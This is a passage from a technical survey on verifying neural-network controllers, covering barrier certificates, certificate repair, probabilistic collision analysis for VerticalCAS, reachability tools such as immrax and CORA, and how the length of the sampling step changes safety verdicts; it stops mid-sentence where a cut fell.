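A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state and, roughly speaking, puts a fence between the states the system visits and the unsafe ones. In discrete time it has to satisfy three conditions, for some constant λ between 0 and 1:

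- Start: B(s) ≤ 0 for every s in S₀.
- Separation: B(s) > 0 for every s in S_u.
- Step: B(F(s, π(s))) ≤ λB(s) for every s outside S_u.

If such a function exists, no trace contains an unsafe state. The start condition gives B(s₀) ≤ 0. Suppose that B(s_k) ≤ 0 for some k. Then s_k is not unsafe, by the separation condition, so the step condition applies and gives B(s_{k+1}) ≤ λB(s_k). Since λ is not negative, B(s_{k+1}) ≤ 0. The same argument applies to s_{k+1} and every later state.

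The value of B can go up along the way. With λ = 0.5, a state with B = −1 may lead to one with B = −0.5. It can approach zero but never cross it. (Zhi and colleagues write 1 − λ where λ stands here, so their constants run in the opposite direction.)

For the running example with δ = 0.5, suppose x starts between 0.5 and 1 and every state with |x| ≥ 1.5 is unsafe. Then B(x) = x² − 1 is a certificate. It is at most zero for the starting states and at least 1.25 for the unsafe ones. Each step multiplies x² by 0.088, so B never increases and the step condition holds with λ = 1.

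The proof covers only traces. Suppose instead that the unsafe states are those from 0.1 to 0.2, which every trajectory crosses between the first two decisions. Define B as −1 at each state that some trace visits and as 1 everywhere else. B meets all three conditions with λ = 1, so it is a valid certificate for a system that enters the unsafe set on every run. The same construction gives a certificate for any system whose traces are safe, so the difficulty is finding one that somebody can check.

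B is often a neural network too. A training program fits it to the three conditions at a sample of states, and a checker then looks for a state where a condition fails. If the checker finds one, the program adds that state to the sample and resumes training.

The checker has to establish that a condition holds at infinitely many states. One way is to test a finite grid of points and require a margin at each. Suppose the difference between the two sides of the condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state is within η of a grid point. If the condition holds with a margin of Lη at every grid point, it holds at every state. A finer grid permits a smaller margin but has more points to test.

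Zhi and colleagues extend certificates to loops with random measurement errors, in which the controller acts on a slightly wrong state. Here B is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set, and its expected value after each step is no higher than its current value. The probability of ever entering the unsafe set is then at most B(s₀). If each run is stopped when it becomes unsafe, and p is the probability that this happens, then the average of B over all runs is at least p, because B is at least 1 on the unsafe runs and at least 0 on the others. That average started at B(s₀) and cannot have risen, so p is at most B(s₀). For example, if B(s₀) is 0.02, the system stays safe forever with a probability of at least 98 percent.

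### Repairing a certificate after deployment

A certificate applies to one unsafe set. If a new obstacle appears, the policy may steer the system into it, and the old certificate no longer holds. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* presents a way to repair the certificate near the obstacle and keep the rest.

The method draws a box around the obstacle. Outside the box, the old policy and certificate stay in force. Inside, the repair program looks for a new certificate, in up to three stages:

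1. It keeps the policy and the inner layers of a certificate network that already exists, and recomputes only the last layer. That layer forms a weighted sum, so the three conditions are linear in its weights, and a standard solver either finds suitable weights or shows that there are none for this grid and margin.
2. If there are none, it adjusts the policy inside the box as well.
3. If that fails too, it trains a new policy and a new certificate for the box from scratch.

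The step condition must also hold when the system crosses the edge of the box. In that case, B comes from one certificate before the step and from the other after it. The program computes which states can enter or leave the box in one step and checks the condition for them.

The tests used four small control problems, including a pendulum and a car that has to get out of a valley, and added five new obstacles to each, one after another. The repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Retraining everything from scratch, with a limit of two hours per attempt, succeeded in three.

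The paper reports an average speed-up of 17.3 over retraining across those three cases. Its running times give individual speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. Most repairs took between 11 and 90 seconds, but the first obstacle in the pendulum problem needed all three stages and took over 15 minutes. Later obstacles took less time because the program could start from a certificate it had already repaired.

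After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2 percent lower than the original policy's. Some loss is expected because the system has to go around the obstacles.

The paper also compares repair with shielding, in which a monitor watches the controller and overrides unsafe actions. Over 200 runs of one problem with three obstacles, shielding took a total of 573 seconds of computation and succeeded in 97 percent of runs, while repair took 96 seconds and succeeded in all of them. Shielding adds a little computation to every run, whereas repair is done once in advance. In another problem the totals were 159 seconds for shielding and 115 for repair, so shielding would have taken less computation for fewer than about 145 runs. The paper therefore claims an advantage for repair only when the obstacles are stationary.

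The method assumes that F and the measured state are exact. It can also miss a collision with a narrow obstacle between two sampled states, as can any proof about traces.

### VerticalCAS, a system that is discrete by design

VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance problem from the first section, was originally defined as a discrete-time model. Its state has four entries: the intruder's altitude h relative to the pilot's aircraft, the climb rate v of the pilot's aircraft, the number of seconds τ until the two aircraft are no longer separated horizontally, and the previous advisory.

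There are nine possible advisories: "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and four that strengthen an earlier climb or descent, to 1,500 or 2,500. (Sasaki and colleagues print these rates as feet per second, which would require a supersonic climb. Katz and colleagues give feet per minute.)

Each second, the previous advisory determines which of the nine networks runs. That network takes h, v and τ and returns nine scores, and the advisory with the highest score goes to the pilot. The pilot then chooses an acceleration a from a short list. After "do not descend", for example, the list is g/4, 7g/24 and g/3 upwards, but the acceleration is zero if the advisory repeats the previous one and the aircraft already complies with it. The map for the next second is

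h → h − v − a/2

v → v + a

τ → τ − 1

previous advisory → new advisory

As in ACAS Xu, the state must include the previous advisory. The term a/2 is the exact effect of one second of constant acceleration on altitude, which Euler's method would omit.

Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, sinking at 22.5 feet per second, and the networks immediately output a pull-up advisory. If the pilot picks the middle acceleration, 9.4 feet per second squared, the aircraft is 111.2 feet above the intruder after one second, 102.8 after two and 103.8 after three, when it is climbing. The gap stays above the 100-foot limit. The true low point, 102.0 feet, falls between the decisions at two and three seconds, so it does not appear in the trace.

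The next table repeats this calculation for all four starting rates in the competition and for two pilots. One pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and the other always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, here g/4. Each gap listed is the smallest at any decision moment when the aircraft starts at 129 feet. The verdicts come from CORA.

| Starting sink rate (ft/s) | Smallest gap, middle (ft) | CORA, middle | Smallest gap, worst (ft) | CORA, worst |
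|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 108.8 | safe | 106.1 | safe |
| 22.5 | 102.8 | safe | 97.7 | violation |
| 25.5 | 94.8 | violation | 88.7 | violation |
| 28.5 | 85.8 | violation | 79.4 | violation |

The hand calculation agrees with CORA in all eight cases, but CORA's proofs also establish that the networks output a pull-up advisory at the first decision. If they instead output "clear of conflict" for one second, with zero acceleration, an aircraft sinking at 22.5 feet per second would be less than 90 feet above the intruder a second later.

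Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time. The benchmark's test is stricter, because it checks only the vertical gap and a violation occurs before the aircraft are close enough horizontally for a near collision. It starts with τ at 25 seconds and runs for ten seconds, so at the end about 15 seconds remain before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

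CORA's developers had to write a custom algorithm for this problem, because the tool does not support discrete time steps with several controllers.

### Putting a probability on a collision

At a starting sink rate of 22.5 feet per second, whether the system is found safe depends entirely on the pilot. A yes-or-no analysis must account for the least helpful pilot, however rare. Katz and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind would label a system unsafe even if the probability of reaching an unsafe state were extremely low. They model VerticalCAS as a Markov decision process and compute an upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision. Their networks are slightly larger than those in the competition and also receive the intruder's climb rate, so results for one set of networks do not carry over to the other.

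The pilot in the model responds a second late and makes mistakes. After a "do not descend" advisory, the aircraft accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5, upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3, or downwards at g/3 with probability 0.2. The intruder accelerates upwards at g/8, downwards at g/8, or not at all, with equal probability.

The range of states is continuous, so Katz and colleagues divide it into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool determines which advisories the network could issue within it, and if there are several, the calculation assumes the most dangerous. Each combination of accelerations carries the cell to a new region, which usually overlaps several other cells. The calculation assigns the combination's whole probability to the most dangerous of these. Collision cells have a collision probability of 1, and the calculation works backwards from them one second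 at a time. Every approximation errs towards overestimating the risk, so the true collision probability in the model cannot exceed the result.

With large cells, this pessimism makes the limit too loose to be useful. In a simplified version in which the intruder starts each step at a fixed rate of descent, 340,000 cells gave a limit of 1.0, which every probability satisfies. Katz and colleagues then split each cell whose possible next cells had very different probabilities. This lowered the limit to 0.0305 with 8.9 million cells, and to 0.0268 with 12 million cells and a further splitting rule.

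The full version took about ten days on nine processor cores. The probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0473 for two aircraft in level flight 40 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. The highest upper bound for any state at 40 seconds is 0.0605, when both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below.

The six percent is an upper limit on the probability of an accident from the worst starting state, with a pilot who accelerates the wrong way a fifth of the time, so it should not be read as an accident rate. Ordinary simulations gave lower probabilities, as expected, but they don't guarantee a limit.

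The Markov assumption can make the model too optimistic. In the model, the pilot's mistakes are independent from one second to the next, so the probability of accelerating the wrong way for five seconds in a row during an alert is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A real pilot who has misheard an advisory will probably keep making the same mistake for several seconds. Adding the pilot's belief to the state could capture this, but the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Katz and colleagues expect their method to work for controllers that take a few physical quantities as input, and to scale badly to controllers that take camera images.

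## The continuous-feedback model: a controller that reacts at every instant

In the continuous-feedback model, the action follows the state at every instant. Putting the policy into the plant's differential equation gives the whole closed loop in one line:

ds/dt = f(s, π(s))

The continuous-feedback model removes the time step δ from the sample-and-hold model and keeps the other five parts. The controller no longer holds an action between samples, so the plant's state alone again determines its future.

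In the running example, the action is always −3x, so dx/dt = x − 3x = −2x, and the solution is x(t) = x(0)e^{−2t}. A plant that starts at 1 is at 0.368 after 0.5 seconds, and it approaches zero without crossing it. With a time step of 0.5 seconds, the same plant under the same network was at −0.297 after 0.5 seconds.

### What the network has to satisfy

In continuous feedback, the network is part of the differential equation. To guarantee a unique solution, the network must therefore be Lipschitz continuous, as the plant dynamics must be, which means that some constant L limits how fast the action changes with the state. A sample-and-hold loop doesn't need this condition on the network, because the action is constant while the plant moves between samples.

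Ordinary feedforward networks meet this condition. A layer's weights can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, and ReLU and tanh never increase it, so the product of the layers' factors is a valid L. For the running example's controller, L is 3. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the same property to bound how far a network can deviate from the model predictive controller it was trained to copy.

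A policy that picks from a short list of actions does not meet this condition, because its output jumps. Suppose the controller in the running example could output only −3 or 3, and chose −3 when x is above zero and 3 otherwise. Starting from x = 0, x cannot rise above zero, because its rate of change above zero is close to −3, and it cannot fall below zero, because its rate of change below zero is close to 3. It cannot stay at zero either, because its rate of change at zero is 3 rather than 0. The equation therefore has no solution starting from x = 0.

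A sampled controller with this policy still has a well-defined trajectory, which zigzags across zero. A broader definition of a solution allows x to stay at zero, but this requires an average action of 0, which the controller cannot output. VerticalCAS and ACAS Xu both have this problem because they choose their actions from a list.

The best safety policy in continuous time is often discontinuous as well. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) study how to keep a system out of states from which failure is unavoidable under the worst disturbance. If the action enters the plant's equation linearly and has fixed limits, the optimal policy is "bang-bang", meaning that it sets each component of the action to its upper or lower limit. Feng and colleagues train networks to imitate such actions, though in discrete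 time. A network with a continuous output can only replace the jump with a steep slope, which makes L large.

### The case for having no time step

Faster control usually performs better. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that a controller that updates more often acts on newer measurements and can correct a disturbance sooner. On this view, continuous feedback is the ideal that engineers approach as they shorten δ. They also call it "the most accurate possible model", which is harder to defend for a controller that runs on a computer.

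The limit is also a single system, because it does not depend on the sampling period δ. In the running example, it is dx/dt = −2x. The sample-and-hold loop instead multiplies x by 3 − 2e^δ at each step, so it is a different system for every δ, and a proof for one value need not hold for another.

The third advantage is that the standard tools for differential equations apply directly. For example, one can use a linear approximation of the equation near a resting point to check whether small errors die out. Barrier certificates also take a simpler form.

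### Barrier certificates in continuous time

Tuncali and colleagues require a differentiable function B. As in discrete time, it must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one, but a flow condition replaces the step condition:

∇B(s) · f(s, π(s)) < 0 for every s with B(s) = 0

The gradient ∇B lists the slope of B in each state variable. Multiplying each slope by that variable's rate of change and adding the results gives the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. The flow condition therefore requires B to be falling wherever it equals zero.

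Suppose a trajectory reached an unsafe state. B would have gone from zero or less to a positive value, so there would have been a last moment when it was zero. Since B was positive from then on, it could not have been falling at that moment, which contradicts the flow condition. This argument covers every instant, whereas the one-step condition of the discrete-time model compares B only at successive decisions. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) notes that such conditions permit violations between decisions.

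B(x) = x² − 1 works again for the running example. Its gradient is 2x and the plant's rate of change is −2x, so B changes at a rate of −4x². At x = 1 and x = −1, where B is zero, that rate is −4.

Tuncali and colleagues use the same cycle of fitting and checking as in discrete time to find a certificate for a less obvious system. Their program fits a positive function W that decreases along simulated trajectories. Once a solver finds no state where W decreases too slowly, the program searches for a constant to subtract from W so that the result separates the starting states from the unsafe ones.

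They tried this on a car that follows a straight path at constant speed V. If e is the distance from the path and θ is the error in direction, their equations simplify to de/dt = V sin θ and dθ/dt = −u, where the network chooses the turn rate u. The team proved that the car never leaves a safe region around the path, and the method worked for networks of a thousand neurons. Their training program simulated the car in discrete time, so the training and the proof used different models of the same loop.

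### An aircraft on a taxiway

Tuncali and colleagues analysed a closed loop with a continuously acting neural-network controller in 2018, and *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) computed reachable sets for one. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore claim too much when they describe their newer study as the first, to their knowledge, to verify such controllers. Their study adds a controller that works from camera images, and a comparison between continuous control and several fixed frequencies.

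The plant is an aircraft that taxis at a constant speed v of 5 metres per second:

dp/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = (v/w) tan φ

Here p is the distance from the centre line, θ is the heading error, φ is the steering angle, and w is the distance between the front and back wheels, which is 5 metres. A network estimates p and θ from an image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

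The numbers are plausible if p is in metres and the angles are in degrees. For example, an aircraft 5 metres from the centreline and parallel to it gets a steering angle of −3.7 degrees, which turns its nose back towards the centreline at 3.7 degrees per second.

The analysis replaces the camera with an image generator, a second network that produces an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image from p, θ and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The generator and the controller together form one network with four inputs.

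ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divide the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 rectangular cells. For each cell, their program does the following:

1. It simulates the aircraft for a short period from random points in the cell, then draws a region around the start and end points and adds a margin.
2. It fits a linear model of the steering angle, φ ≈ a₁p + a₂θ + b, to the network's outputs in that region. It also records the largest difference between the network and the model in each direction.
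3. It uses CORA, the reachability tool from the competition, to compute every state the aircraft can enter during the period if the steering angle follows the linear model plus any error in the recorded range. If some of those states lie outside the region, the program enlarges the region and tries again.
4. It draws an arrow from the cell to every cell that the aircraft may occupy at the end of the period.

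The arrows form a graph. The analysis still proceeds in periods, but the steering angle responds continuously within each one.

To check whether the aircraft stays on the runway, the program follows the arrows backwards from the unsafe cells and counts every cell it never reaches as safe. To check whether the aircraft settles near the centre line, the program follows the arrows forwards until the set of occupied cells stops changing.

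For comparison, the team adapted the method to controllers that run at a fixed frequency. At 1 Hz, with the aircraft starting up to 10 metres off centre and up to 10 degrees off course, the reachable set settled near the centre line after 20 seconds, as it had in an earlier baseline study. The next table gives the results for staying on the runway.

| Control frequency | Cells counted as safe |
|---|---|
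| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with a wider error range | 83% |

The continuous analysis does better than the analyses at 10 and 100 Hz, but slightly worse than those at 1 and 2 Hz.

Not all of these percentages are proven. A cell's result holds only if the difference between the network and the linear model stays within the recorded range throughout the region. The team used two network verifiers to check this, but they were inconclusive for about 80 percent of the cells, even though one had up to 12 hours per cell. Of the remaining cells, most passed and a few failed by about 5 percent. The team then widened every range by 10 percent, which gave the 83 percent in the last row but does not settle the undecided cells.

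### Why faster controllers were harder to verify

A real aircraft would behave much the same at any of these frequencies, despite the drop from 90 percent to zero. If the estimates of p and θ were perfect, small errors would shrink by about 20 percent per second under continuous steering and by about 23 percent per second at 1 Hz.

The drop comes from rounding. At the end of each control step, the fixed-frequency analysis replaces the exact reachable set with all the cells the set touches, which enlarges it. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft moves 87 centimetres sideways in one second but less than one centimetre in a hundredth of a second. The rounding can add almost a whole cell either way, and at 100 Hz it happens a hundred times as often as at 1 Hz.

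Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, had already found this effect in a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, a result that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues cite as their motivation. The controller ran at 20 Hz, and each cell covered 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. With rounding after every step, the analysis could not prove any cell safe.

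A car almost 60 metres from the obstacle and rolling at less than 0.3 metres per second moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step. If it starts at the edge of its cell, that is enough to enter the next one, and the analysis then treats every position in that cell as possible, including the far edge. After about a hundred steps, or five seconds, the possible positions extend all the way to the obstacle, even though the car is nearly stationary.

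Cai and colleagues reduced the problem by merging three control steps into one large network, which let them analyse three steps without rounding in between. This still left 38.7 percent of the cells undecided. Slowing the controller to 10 Hz lowered the figure to 7.4 percent, and slowing it to 5 Hz lowered it to 3.5 percent. In simulation, however, the slower controllers were slightly more dangerous, with 1.7 percent more unsafe cells at 10 Hz and 4.4 percent more at 5 Hz than at 20 Hz. Choosing a controller by verified area alone would therefore favour the 5 Hz one, which was the least safe of the three in simulation.

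Sasaki and colleagues suspect a related cause for the difficulty of balancing a pole on a cart, one of the competition's hardest problems, in which the controller acts every 0.02 seconds. With continuous feedback, rounding no longer depends on how often the controller acts, because the analyst can freely choose the length of the analysis period.

### immrax: one trajectory that encloses the others

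The competition tool immrax builds an embedding system instead of using a grid of cells. The embedding system is a larger differential equation, and a single trajectory of it encloses all the trajectories of the original system (*immrax*, 2024).

In the simplest version, the embedding system tracks a lower and an upper limit for each state variable, and these limits form a box. Each upper limit rises at least as fast as the variable can rise at any state on that side of the box, and each lower limit falls at least as fast as the variable can fall on the opposite side. No trajectory can therefore leave the box.

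The quality of the result depends on how the tool treats the network. In the running example, if x starts between 0.5 and 1, the actions lie between −3 and −1.5. A tool that uses only this range must allow for the weakest correction at the upper limit of x and the strongest at the lower limit. Repeating this at every instant makes the computed box 7.4 times as wide after half a second, whereas the true set shrinks to 0.37 times its original width.

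immrax therefore uses CROWN, a method that bounds a network's output from above and below by linear functions of the state. These bounds preserve the fact that a larger x gets a stronger correction, and *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* shows how to combine them with the plant's embedding system. In the running example the linear bounds are exact, so both limits follow dx/dt = −2x and the box shrinks as it should.

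With several state variables, even the best box can be a poor fit, because the true set may be long, thin and tilted. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, provide the theory for a second algorithm, which uses shapes with tilted faces. Each face is a limit of the form α · (s − c) ≤ y, where c is a trajectory through the middle of the set, α gives the direction of the face and y its offset. The algorithm changes α over time according to

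dα/dt = −α Df(c)

where Df(c) is the table of slopes of the closed loop's rate of change at c. This cancels the linear part of the motion, so y has to grow only to cover disturbances and the curvature of f. The running example has neither. There, α grows as e^{2t} while y stays constant, and the enclosed set shrinks as e^{−2t}, exactly as the true set does. (In practice a computer solves the embedding system by numerical integration, which adds a small error that the theorem does not cover.)

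This approach can be fast. In one competition problem, tools must check whether a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows suddenly. immrax verified that it does in 0.12 seconds, while the fastest other tool took 0.49 seconds. On a problem in which a robot steers around an obstacle, immrax had to split the starting set into 225 pieces and took 33 seconds, while CORA took 2.3 seconds. The times are not strictly comparable, because the other tools analysed the sample-and-hold loop. immrax's verdict on the pendulum differs from theirs. For a satellite-like attitude problem, the competition report's table lists a violation, but its text describes a successful proof.

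### From the limit back to a computer

No digital controller acts at infinite frequency, which is the obvious objection to this model. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues accept that real systems run neither continuously nor at a perfectly fixed frequency. The usual reply is that a sampled loop is a continuous one with an added error that can be bounded.

Suppose the network has Lipschitz constant L_π and the state never moves faster than M. During one time step the state moves by at most Mδ, so the held action differs from the action that continuous feedback would give by at most L_π M δ. If an error of one unit in the action changes the plant's rate of change by at most K, the sampled loop follows the continuous-feedback equation with a disturbance of at most E = K L_π M δ. After time t, the gap between the two trajectories is at most

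(E / L)(e^{Lt} − 1)

where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole closed loop. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) uses a bound of this kind for a different error, the one that arises when a network only approximates the intended control law.

In the running example with δ = 0.1, the sampled state after half a second is 0.307 and the continuous one is 0.368, a gap of 0.061. With δ = 0.01 the gap is 0.0056. The formula gives 0.57 and 0.052, which are about nine times too large, but its estimate shrinks at the right rate as δ decreases. The estimate also grows exponentially with t, so it is useless for long runs unless one can show that neighbouring trajectories of the loop converge, as they do here.

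A barrier certificate can avoid the exponential growth if it has some slack. At x = 1, holding the action changes the rate of B = x² − 1 from −4 to 2(1 − 3x_k), where x_k is the state at the last decision. This is still negative if x_k was above 1/3, so the certificate remains valid as long as x moves by less than 2/3 in one step. From any state between −1 and 1, that is true for time steps up to 0.287 seconds. (The test is cautious, since the loop also stays between −1 and 1 with a step of 0.5 seconds.)

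*Unifying Complementarity Constraints and Control Barrier Functions for Safe Whole-Body Robot Control* (2025) describes a general method for using Lipschitz constants to determine how much slack a held action needs. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) certifies a barrier in continuous time and then tightens the condition by a margin that depends on the sampling period. This keeps the plant safe throughout each hold if the controller can find an action that satisfies the tightened condition. These controllers solve an optimisation problem at each sample and can account for the margin when they do. Because a trained network cannot do this, someone has to check beforehand that its actions leave enough slack.

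Longer time steps also increase the effect of the network's errors. *Sampling-Horizon Neural Operator Predictors for Nonlinear Control under Delayed Inputs* (2026) studies controllers that use a network to predict the plant's state. In one of its two schemes, the bound on the remaining control error contains the factor e^{C_f(1+C_κ)h}, where h is the sampling interval and C_f and C_κ are constants that depend on the plant and the feedback law. For example, if C_f = 1 and C_κ = 3, the factor is 1.2 for an interval of 0.05 seconds and 7.4 for one of 0.5 seconds.

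The reply to the objection therefore holds only for those who calculate the bound. The taxiing study and immrax's competition results do not include one, so both describe the ideal loop. For a policy that jumps between discrete actions, L_π does not exist, so the error cannot be bounded this way.

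## What the length of the time step changes

The running example shows where the three models agree and differ. Its plant is dx/dt = x + u, and its network outputs −3x. Under continuous feedback, the state decays to zero from any starting point. This model has no time step, so it can't be used to detect when a time step is too long.

With sample-and-hold, each step multiplies the state by 3 − 2e^δ. The state dies out only if that factor lies between −1 and 1. It is below 1 for every positive δ, but it is above −1 only while e^δ is less than 2, which gives

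δ < ln 2 ≈ 0.693 seconds

When the time step is exactly ln 2, each step multiplies the state by −1, so a state that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever. With any longer time step, each overshoot is bigger than the one before.

The forward Euler map, which uses the initial rate of change for the whole step, gives

x_{k+1} = x_k + δ(x_k − 3x_k) = (1 − 2δ) x_k

This factor stays above −1 until δ reaches 1. For every time step between 0.693 and 1 second, the Euler model therefore settles while the real loop diverges. The table shows the factor by which each model multiplies the state in one step.

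| δ (s) | Continuous feedback | Sample-and-hold | Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.549 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | −0.297 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.273 | −0.831 | −0.300 |
| 0.8 | 0.202 | −1.451 | −0.600 |
| 1.0 | 0.135 | −2.437 | −1.000 |

With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the choice of model hardly matters. At 0.8 seconds, the continuous model predicts a smooth decay and the Euler model predicts a shrinking oscillation, but the plant's state actually diverges.

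Euler's method is inaccurate here because x falls faster as the step goes on. At x = 1 the action is −3 and x falls at 2 per second. Euler's method keeps that rate for the whole 0.8 seconds and gives x = −0.6. In the real plant, the term x at first offsets part of the action, but it shrinks as x falls and adds to the action once x is negative, so by the end of the step x is falling at 4.45 per second.

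### A valid proof about the wrong system

Suppose we use the barrier function from the discrete-time section, B(x) = x² − 1, to certify this loop at δ = 0.8. The starting states run from 0.5 to 1, and every state with |x| ≥ 1.5 is unsafe. In the Euler model each step multiplies x² by 0.36, so B satisfies the step condition with λ = 0.36 at every state. The start and separation conditions hold as before, so the certificate is valid for the Euler model.

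Starting from 1, the real loop goes to −1.451 and then to 2.106, so it is unsafe by the second step. Starting from 0.5, it goes to −0.726, then 1.053, then −1.528, and becomes unsafe at the third step. Every starting state in the set leads to a violation within 2.4 seconds.

The error in Euler's method doesn't have a predictable direction. For example, the plant dx/dt = −10x, with no controller, settles almost at once. With a step of 0.3 seconds, Euler's method multiplies the state by −2 at each step and so predicts that it diverges.

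The limit on δ also depends on how hard the controller pushes. If the action is −Kx for some K above 1, the same calculation gives

δ < ln( (K + 1) / (K − 1) )

Increasing K from 1.5 to 10 shortens the longest stable step from about 1.6 seconds to 0.2 seconds. With continuous feedback, the loop is stable for every K above 1, and a larger K makes the state decay faster. A designer who looks only at the continuous model will therefore tend to favour a large K, even though it tolerates sampling worst. For a trained network, K corresponds roughly to the slope of its output with respect to the state, which the designer usually doesn't set directly.

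### Shorter steps usually help

The standard remedy is to shorten the step. In one version, called emulation, control engineers design a controller for continuous time, ignoring sampling, and then run it fast enough for the difference not to matter. Nešić and Loría, in *On uniform asymptotic stability of time-varying parameterized discrete-time cascades*, accept that sampling fast enough generally makes this work, but note that the hardware may not be able to run at the necessary rate. Nešić and Postoyan report that the longest permissible sampling period for emulation can now be estimated without excessive caution.

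Nešić and Loría also give an example in which shortening the step doesn't help at all. The plant is in effect a cart on a frictionless track, with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = u

The controller u = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/δ is designed for the Euler model, where it makes the cart settle at zero for every time step shorter than half a second.

If the real cart starts at position 0 with a velocity of 1 metre per second, the action is −2/δ, which changes the velocity from 1 to −1 over one step. The cart rolls out to δ/4 metres and is back at position 0 when the controller next samples it. During the next step it makes the same movement on the other side. The cart therefore moves back and forth forever, whatever the value of δ, while every recorded position is zero. With a step of 0.1 seconds, it travels 2.5 centimetres to each side under accelerations of 20 metres per second squared.

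The trouble comes from dividing by δ. Euler's method omits the effect of the held force on the position, which is ½δ²u. For a fixed force, that term becomes negligible as δ shrinks. Here the force grows as δ shrinks, so the omitted term is −½δ(x₁ + 2x₂), which stays as important as the other changes in the step. Nešić and Postoyan warn that some controllers do even worse, stabilising the approximate model but destabilising the exact one at every sampling period. A smooth network with fixed weights avoids this problem because its output for a given state doesn't change with δ. Retraining it for each new step length removes that protection.

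Nešić and Postoyan mention that sampling can also make a plant uncontrollable, but only at certain step lengths. For example, suppose a weight on a frictionless spring swings once per second and its controller also acts once per second. A constant force shifts the centre of the swing, but after one full swing the weight is back at the same position and velocity. The controller therefore reads the same state at every step, whatever force it applies. With a step of 0.9 or 1.1 seconds, the force would change the next state.

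### The pendulum on which the tools disagree

These examples can all be solved by hand, but a neural-network controller from the 2026 competition shows the same kind of disagreement. It balances the pendulum from the first section, whose angular velocity follows dω/dt = 2 sin θ + 8T, and it chooses a new torque T every 0.05 seconds. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright (57 to 67 degrees), with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2 radians per second, so it is either still or falling further. From 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start, its angle has to stay between 0 and 1 radian.

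Sasaki and colleagues report that three tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, proved this for the sample-and-hold loop. The fastest took 0.6 seconds and the other two about 4 seconds each. immrax, which treats the network as continuous feedback, found a violation instead. In its counterexample, the pendulum starts in the upper corner of the starting set, at 1.175 radians and falling at 0.2 radians per second, and is still outside the limit after half a second.

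The proof and the counterexample concern different systems with the same plant and network, so neither result refutes the other.

The controller with perfectly fresh information probably fails because it eases off earlier than one that holds its torque. A typical controller eases off as the pendulum swings back towards upright. A held torque is slightly out of date, so a controller that uses one eases off later, pulls harder on average and gets the pendulum inside the limit sooner. In the running example, too, the sampled loop with a step of 0.1 seconds approaches zero faster than the continuous one.

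Running this network on a much faster computer, with a much shorter time step, would make the proven controller fail the requirement. The error bound in the previous section showed that the sampled trajectory gets arbitrarily close to the continuous one as δ shrinks. The continuous trajectory is outside the limit at 0.5 seconds, so the sampled pendulum must also break the requirement for every δ below some threshold shorter than 0.05 seconds.

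A longer time step does not by itself make the tools' verdicts differ. All four tools, including immrax, prove the requirement for two controllers of a cart on a spring, which act only every 0.5 seconds. The verdicts also agree for the car that follows another, with a step of 0.1 seconds, and for the more robust of two robot-navigation controllers, with a step of 0.2 seconds. They differ for the pendulum, which has the shortest step of these systems. This seems to be because its slowest trajectories only just meet a deadline, so a small change in timing is enough to change the verdict.

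The same disagreement appeared in the previous year's competition, the first in which immrax took part. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, attribute it to the difference in models. They list attitude control as a second case, as do Sasaki and colleagues in 2026. That case is much weaker evidence, because the 2026 table and text contradict each other about immrax's result. The problem statement is also unclear, because it says that the system should avoid an unsafe set and then that the aim is to show that this "does not hold". The other three tools prove that the system does avoid the set. The mismatch could be a difference between models or a difference in what counts as success.

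### What happens between two samples

So far this section has considered only the plant's state at each time step. Even a map that gives those states exactly does not describe the motion between steps.

Suppose a vehicle drives in a straight line at 5 metres per second and its controller acts every 0.2 seconds. The trace records it at 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres. If an obstacle occupies the stretch from 2.25 to 2.75 metres, the vehicle is inside it from 0.45 to 0.55 seconds, but the nearest recorded states are at 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, so no recorded state is unsafe. The trace can miss any obstacle shorter than a metre in this way if it lies between two recorded positions.

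A margin fixes the problem. At any moment between two samples, the nearer of the two is at most δ/2 away in time. If the speed never exceeds v, the vehicle is then at most vδ/2 away from that sample in space. So if every recorded position is more than

vδ/2

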